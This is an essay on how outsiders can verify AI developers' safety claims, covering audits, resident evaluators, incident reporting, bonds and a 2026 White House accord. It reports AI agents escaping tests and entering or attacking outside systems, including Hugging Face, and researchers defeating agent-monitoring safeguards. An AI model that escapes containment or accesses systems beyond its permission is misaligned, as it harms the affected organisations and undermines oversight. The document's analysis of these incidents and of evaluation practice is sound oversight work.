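Anthropic's use of pirated books is better established than any deception about its safety policy. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that copyright law allowed Anthropic to train its models on books, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. He wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and found that one of its founders knew the first collection was pirated.

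That September, before a trial on the pirated copies, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It did not admit liability. The company stressed that the judge had found its training lawful and said the agreement would resolve the plaintiffs' remaining "legacy claims".

A settlement alone would be weak evidence, but here a judge had already ruled on the main legal question and Anthropic did not dispute that it had downloaded the books. Knowingly taking pirated copies is an integrity violation because it disregards an accepted principle, but it is not a lie about safety. Similarly, American courts generally do not count simple theft as a crime of dishonesty when assessing a witness's honesty.

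The books are therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic reports its test results truthfully. They are more relevant to whether it will keep its commitments, because they show that the company once set a rule aside when following it would have been slow and expensive. The company would face the same kind of pressure if it had promised to delay a profitable model.

### Credit for disclosing a failure

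In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The incidents are well established because Anthropic admitted them, but the explanation that the tests were misconfigured is Anthropic's own. That explanation describes a competence violation. The affected organisations can compare Anthropic's account with their own logs, but the public cannot.

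A disclosure like this should lower an outsider's confidence that Anthropic can contain its models, but it may raise their confidence that Anthropic will report problems. The second effect depends on whether the incidents would have become public anyway.

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic, and that an honest company would disclose such an incident 90% of the time. If opportunistic companies expect to keep the secret and would disclose only 10% of the time, a disclosure raises the outsider's confidence in the company's honesty from 50% to 90%. If they expect exposure and would disclose 70% of the time, confidence rises only to 56%.

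Anthropic's case probably falls somewhere between these. The affected organisations might never have noticed the activity, or might not have traced it to Claude. But that summer OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the FTC opened its inquiry into both companies, which made exposure more likely than usual. Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, and more if it came before anyone outside the company had asked.

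### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Center argued that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and also cited the February policy change. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and Future of Life Institute head Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

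The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They are too varied to dismiss easily as a faction, but they may have agreed on little beyond the sentence they signed. Someone who thinks Anthropic should stop and someone who thinks its warnings are hypocritical could both call the company unsafe. Most signatories had no access to Anthropic's internal tests, so their number adds little evidence about how safe its models are.

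The charge of racing has some support from inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic because both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Resigning makes his sincerity more credible, as refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers did for Kokotajlo, but his statement is still one researcher's judgement of other people's priorities.

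Anthropic's published answer to this kind of charge is the argument it made in February that a careful developer has to stay near the front to influence how the technology turns out. The statement's organisers had already considered where that reasoning leads, and in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* they described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which then encourages companies to loosen them further. Both could be right, because each company may have good reason to relax its rules if the others will not stop, and the result may still be worse for everyone.

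The statement did not obviously deter investors. The Associated Press reported that the offering raised about $81 billion and that the shares rose 17% on their first day. But investors were judging future profits, and people who own no shares would bear much of the harm if Anthropic's models proved dangerous.

### When a warning counts as a statement against interest

Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX also endorsed a potential pause that weekend. Olson (2026) reports in the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics quickly accused the companies of protecting themselves. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was expected to seek about $100 billion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to shape rules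 in their own favour. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley had also pointed out that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage.

People generally believe statements that hurt the speaker. Under a similar principle in the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit an absent person's earlier statement if it was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A company's statement that its own product is dangerous seems to meet that test, but a call for everyone to slow down may not.

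An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a leading developer has an even chance of keeping its lead and earning $100 billion or losing it and earning $40 billion, so its expected earnings are $70 billion. Suppose also that slowing down costs it a tenth of its earnings.

| What happens | Chance of keeping the lead | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 50% | $70 billion |
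| Everyone slows down | 80% | $79 billion |
| Only this developer slows down | 20% | $47 billion |

On these assumptions, slowing down would be against the developer's interest if it did so alone, but in its interest if others did too. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and in September it called for a joint slowdown. A company protecting its lead would do both, but so would one that had sincerely come to believe that pausing alone does no good, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the promise.

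The rivals' support complicates the critics' case, because OpenAI and Google had little reason to back a plan that would only have preserved Anthropic's lead. But the companies might still have gained as a group, since controls on AI could lead to restrictions on the cheaper Chinese models that many American businesses use.

It is also unclear how the warning affected the share sale. Markets dipped on the Monday after the call, and a real slowdown could have delayed the products that investors were paying for. But warning that AI is dangerously powerful is also a way to advertise its power, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose its risks. Amodei had given similar warnings for years before the sale, which suggests that he believes them, but they had also become part of Anthropic's appeal to corporate customers.

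Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. When sincerity and self-interest would both lead someone to call for a slowdown, the call is weak evidence of which is stronger. Critics and supporters would both learn more from a rule that hurt the leading company most. In November Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, along with outside evaluators inside laboratories. The wait might hurt the leader most, because whichever company was ahead would have to wait first, giving the others time to catch up.

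### Whether the public tells AI companies apart

The arguments over Anthropic's policy assume that people judge each company by its own record. Recent polls show widespread distrust of AI but do not show that people judge companies this way. Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Gallup found nearly half of American adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, and that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains. Most Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

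These questions are about AI or business in general. To find out whether the public distinguishes between companies, a pollster would have to ask about each by name, before and after an event such as the Hugging Face attack. People would be judging companies by their records if trust in OpenAI fell much further than trust in its rivals, and judging the industry as a whole if trust in all of them fell by a similar amount.

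Amodei thinks the distrust is much older than AI. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the promised benefits. He also thought curing cancer would do more for trust than an advertising campaign about curing it.

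His explanation is plausible, but it also clears him of causing the problem. Decades-old suspicion cannot easily explain why trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years and then fell. Something more recent must have contributed, perhaps the industry's conduct or fear of losing jobs.

Gioino suggests that Amodei's warnings are part of the cause. She argues that Anthropic's talk of danger makes all AI companies look dangerous, including Anthropic, and compares this to airline advertising, where companies learned to avoid the word "safe" because it reminded passengers of crashes. Her evidence is the history of airline marketing, which is suggestive at best. Her advice would also be bad for the public if it led companies to say less about real risks.

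If people do judge the industry as a whole, a company benefits less from a good record and suffers less from a bad one. Suppose five companies of equal size share a single reputation, and one of them deceives the public in a way that loses the industry $10 billion in business. The deceiver loses only $2 billion, and the four honest companies lose the other $8 billion. An honest company would then have a financial reason to want its rivals' claims checked as well as its own.

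Some audiences do tell the companies apart. Gioino notes that Anthropic's caution has appealed to engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors. They are the most likely to have read the original commitment to pause, and Anthropic risked losing their trust when it withdrew that commitment.

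## Commitments that outsiders can check

Anthropic could withdraw its commitment to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Most of the AI industry's safety promises have also been voluntary, and researchers have now scored enough of them to give a rough idea of how well companies keep them.

The oldest large set of commitments dates from July 2023, when President Biden's White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies made the same commitments that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous flaws, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Some of the promises called for third-party oversight but, as O'Brien and Miller wrote for the Associated Press at the time, did not specify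 who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. One vague promise about risks to society became four questions, including whether the company protects children. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They gave a point only if the company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

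The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, which makes the 76% less impressive. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did best at marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it (92%), partly because companies that make no images or audio automatically got full marks. They did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above 67% it can't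 exceed 21%.) Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights.

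A point is weak evidence too, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, but a New Mexico jury later found that it had deceived the public about children's safety. The scores therefore measure how well a company documents its efforts, and a company with a bad record can do that as well as any other. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable, for example through a report after six months on what the company did about each promise.

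### Weaker promises by July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, rates AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. According to the institute's summary, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France failed.

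The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some, including Anthropic, had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers also thought the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

The grades are opinions, which the institute averages while keeping each reviewer's marks confidential, so readers can't see how far the panel disagreed. Several reviewers are open critics of the industry, and the institute's head later signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. But the finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' judgement, because anyone can compare a company's old safety framework with its new one. Publishing the frameworks let outsiders see companies retreat from their pledges but did not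 penalize them for it, and four competing companies all retreated in the same way.

### What an audit adds to a doubtful word

In the worked example at the start, a regulator thought a product had a 70% chance of being safe, and a known liar's assurance did not change that. Suppose an independent auditor then examines the product, and that this auditor passes 95% of safe products and mistakenly passes 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 665 of the 700 safe ones and 30 of the 300 unsafe ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the regulator's belief that the product is safe to 665/695, or about 96%. An assurance from a developer with no bad record would have raised it to the same level.

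The result depends heavily on how many unsafe products the auditor passes. If the company chose a lenient auditor, or chose what the auditor saw, the audit might pass half of them. Then 150 unsafe products pass along with the 665 safe ones, and confidence that a product that passed is safe reaches only about 82%. This weakness is hard to spot from outside because a lenient auditor passes safe products exactly as often as a careful one.

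A company can also get a misleading pass from careful auditors by hiring three and publishing only the best result. If each auditor has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe product and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. A regulator who doesn't know about the other two audits would believe the product is 96% likely to be safe, when the correct figure is about 90%.

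| Who vouches for the product | Chance of passing it if it is unsafe | Belief that it is safe, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Developer whose word is worth nothing | 100% | 70% |
| Auditor, with the company choosing the auditor or the evidence | 50% | 82% |
| Best result from three careful auditors | 27% | 90% |
| One careful auditor | 10% | 96% |

If a careful auditor refused to pass a product, the regulator's belief that it is safe would fall to about 11%, so a company that expects to fail has a strong reason to keep the result private. A contract that lets the auditor publish every result would stop the company from hiding a failure, or from commissioning three audits and publishing only the best result. The contract would not help if the company controls what the auditor sees.

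### From ten mechanisms to evaluators in the building

Much of the current debate goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), in which Brundage, Avin and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, asked how developers could make claims that other people can test. They thought published ethical principles were not enough, because outsiders could not tell whether a company followed them. They described ten mechanisms that might help, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents, and logs that would let an auditor reconstruct how a developer built a system.

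Another of the ten was precisely measuring how much computing power a project uses. This would have helped outsiders check OpenAI's later pledge of a fifth of its computing power.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Funding is still a problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

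More recent proposals focus more on how a company behaves while it develops a model. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that the FTC planned to question, argued in January 2025 that testing models before release was not an adequate way to manage their risks, because models can be dangerous before they are released. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The following month, agents running on that model and another escaped from OpenAI's internal tests and attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders need to inspect the environment where a developer tests its models as well as evaluate what the models can do.

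The table compares six instruments that a company or a regulator could use. Whistleblower protection and financial bonds were not among the ten mechanisms from 2020.

| Instrument | What it can verify | Who controls access | Who sees the result | What failure costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether safeguards exist and work when the auditor looks | Usually the company | The company, and others if the contract allows | Little, unless a law or a customer requires a pass |
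| Resident evaluators | Daily conduct, including work on unreleased models | The company, unless a law says otherwise | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish | Bad publicity |
| Incident reporting | That particular failures happened | The company, unless victims notice | A regulator or the public | Depends on the penalty for concealment |
| Whistleblower protection | What staff knew, and when | Individual employees | Regulators, courts or the press | Possibly lawsuits and fines |
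| Published test data | Particular results that others can repeat | The company, which picks the tests | Everyone | Loss of credibility |
| Penalty or bond | Nothing by itself | Whoever decides that there was a breach | Usually everyone | The sum at stake |

### Access that a company can take away

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the results. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit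 that studies biological threats, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

Some evidence suggests that letting outsiders test a developer's safeguards is useful. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered previously unknown weaknesses, and METR published accounts of both. An auditor who only compared the companies' procedures with their paperwork, as PwC did with Facebook's privacy controls, would probably have missed these weaknesses.

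Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors, like the FAA inspectors in Boeing's factories, have legal authority and can't be removed by the companies they oversee, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

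I think that objection goes too far, because evaluators with no authority can still publish what they find. But it does identify when the arrangement is most likely to fail, since a company has the most reason to remove evaluators when it is about to do something indefensible. The company could sign a fixed-term contract with them and promise to announce publicly, within days, if it ended their access early, so that outsiders would know when to worry even if they didn't know the reason.

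A company can also leave the evaluators in place and control what they see. When METR reviewed a 2025 report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this private evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic left anything out. Giving evaluators access like an employee's should reduce this problem, because they could then search for documents themselves without having to know what to request.

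### Reports from companies, victims and staff

Several developers now report incidents voluntarily. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI published an incident-reporting scheme in September after identifying six new incidents of its own. The scheme involves third-party auditors in more complex cases, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness was good but "only based on their goodwill". California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but the public has no right to see those reports.

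The main weakness of incident reporting is that outsiders don't know how many incidents a company left out. Biologists have the same problem when they count fish, and they partly solve it by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents, and the organisations whose systems its agents entered separately report 20. If 12 of those 20 are also on the developer's list, the developer seems to be reporting about 60% of incidents, so the true total is about 100 (60 / 0.6).

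The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the victims' incidents are a fair sample, and large attacks are more likely both to alarm a victim and to appear in the developer's logs. It also needs a second list that the developer doesn't control. A public body that took reports from both victims and developers could make this calculation routinely, and a developer that knew about it would have less reason to leave incidents out.

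Whistleblowers can reveal what people in the company knew when it made an assurance, which auditors and incident reports often miss. Haugen's documents showed this for Instagram, and no test of the app could have. The company does not decide what a whistleblower sees, but it can make speaking out very expensive, as OpenAI's exit agreements did.

A written whistleblowing policy is a poor guide to whether staff can speak freely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta. Outsiders could more easily check a commitment to publish the standard employment and exit contracts and to release all former staff from any promise of silence about safety, because former employees could confirm that the company had done it. Protecting whistleblowers still can't guarantee that one will come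 forward, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of good conduct in a small team whose members all agree with one another.

### Test results and money at risk

Published data require the least trust when outsiders can compare them with other records, as they can with Waymo's crash list. Outsiders have no such records for most AI test results, and a developer can leave out the tests that went badly. Announcing the tests before running them would make most of this selection impossible to hide, and medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. A developer worried about revealing its methods could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the test plan, a short string of characters that in practice matches only that document. When the developer later released the plan, anyone could confirm that it was unchanged. This would prove when the developer chose its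 tests, but not that it ran them honestly or that the tests were good.

An AI developer could back a particular commitment with a bond, depositing money with a third party and forfeiting it if an independent panel found that the developer had broken the commitment. American coal companies must similarly post bonds before they mine, and can lose the money if they don't restore the land.

A bond has to be large to be informative. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by breaking a promise to delay a launch, and a breach has a 25% chance of being discovered. An opportunist would break the promise unless the bond exceeded $800 million ($200 million / 0.25). An honest developer that saw a 1% chance of losing an $800 million bond through a mistaken ruling would expect to lose $8 million, plus the cost of tying up the money. Offering the bond would be a costly signal because it is much cheaper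 for a company that means to keep its promise. By comparison, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would, at the same 25% chance, deter only breaches worth less than $250,000, if the developer weighed only the penalty against the gain.

I know of no leading AI developer that has posted such a bond. One obstacle is that someone has to decide whether the company broke its word, and the disputes over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggest this is hard when the wording is loose. A bond may also make the company less candid, because having $800 million at stake would add to the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. It would be safer to attach the bond to conduct that leaves little room for judgement, such as publishing every audit or reporting every known incident within a week, so that the company would lose money over a bad result only if it hid it.

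### The dispute over METR

Many of these plans rely on METR, but critics doubt it is independent enough. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think the established evaluators are too close to the leading companies, and some critics object to METR's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety.

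Gyges argues largely from METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

METR's answer is mostly about money and disclosure. It told Curi that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. On its donation page, METR says it can't accept gifts made by those companies' employees or at their direction. It also says that it uses its reports on companies to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. It does accept access to the companies' models and free use of them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't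 need a developer's fee to survive.

METR's staff have connections to AI developers partly because the work requires expertise. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers. The FAA has a similar difficulty with aircraft.

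METR's answer about money is good, and better than PwC or Accenture could give, since the companies they assessed were paying them. Its answer about Christiano is less complete, because someone can have an interest in a company's goodwill before an appointment takes effect. Adding the date when OpenAI first approached him would make it stronger. Nothing public suggests that the marriage affected the investigation, but outsiders rely on an evaluator so that they don't have to trust the company, and they shouldn't have to put much trust in the evaluator either.

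METR depends on the companies most for access. If it published a harsh review, a company could decline to work with it again, and METR would lose the access that makes its work valuable. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has an independence standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard can't stop companies from using future access as leverage. He also says that its employment check overlooks recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman is a hostile reader who regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, but the standard is public, so anyone can check his criticisms against it. Banning job offers for a year or two after an evaluation would be an easy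 way to close one of the gaps.

Evaluators' independence from one another may matter as much as their independence from the companies. If two careful auditors each pass an unsafe product 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will pass it only 1% of the time. One pass then raises belief in the product's safety from 70% to about 96%, and a second raises it to about 99.5%. If the auditors trained together, use the same tests and miss the same problems, the second pass adds almost nothing. A company that wanted to be believed would therefore do well to add an evaluator without close ties to METR, even a less expert one.

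Other possible evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients who pay them. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would look hard for faults, but it would also have reason to exaggerate them, and few companies would show a competitor their unreleased work. A government evaluator would have legal authority but might share its government's wish to see the industry succeed. METR itself once disclaimed the auditing role that others now give it. It said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that its early evaluations were informal pilots and that it had no formal arrangements or guaranteed access. METR now has far deeper access at Anthropic, but that access is still not guaranteed.

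### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's text. Each company promised to monitor its models, during training and after release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, as will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

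This is more specific than the 2023 commitments because it gives an outsider a definite job. But under the reported text, the company can choose the auditor and decide what the auditor sees. In the example above, those choices cut belief from 96% to 82%. The board committee is the only named recipient of the auditor's reports. The public would get even less than under Meta's settlement with the states, which provides for public summaries.

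*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company gives details |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the auditor confirms it |
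| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

Some of the commitments are worded more weakly than others. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no completed audit by the summer.

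The order of the deadlines is also a concern. Companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for setting the internal standards those auditors will apply. An honest auditor can pass a company that sets itself an easy standard, as Facebook's privacy assessments showed. This would matter less if all six companies adopted the same standards. They agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but in September a White House official told Curi that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything".

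Everything in the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press report from October, found investors and founders in San Francisco delighted with the administration's approach. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House task force on AI told developers that month to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord sets no penalty for such a failure.

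A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes false statements about keeping it. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, the FTC could treat that as ordinary deception. The signatories also acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord into law. Congress could then decide what the text leaves to the companies, including who chooses the auditor and who reads the report.

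A company that wants more credibility than its rivals can act without waiting for Congress. All six companies must sign a contract with an auditor by the end of December, and any of them could publish it with the fee and trade secrets removed. Readers would see whether the auditor may examine whatever it likes, publish without permission, and keep the job if the company is unhappy. A company whose contract allowed none of these things would be embarrassed to publish it, so readers could learn something from the choice to publish even before the auditor had found anything.
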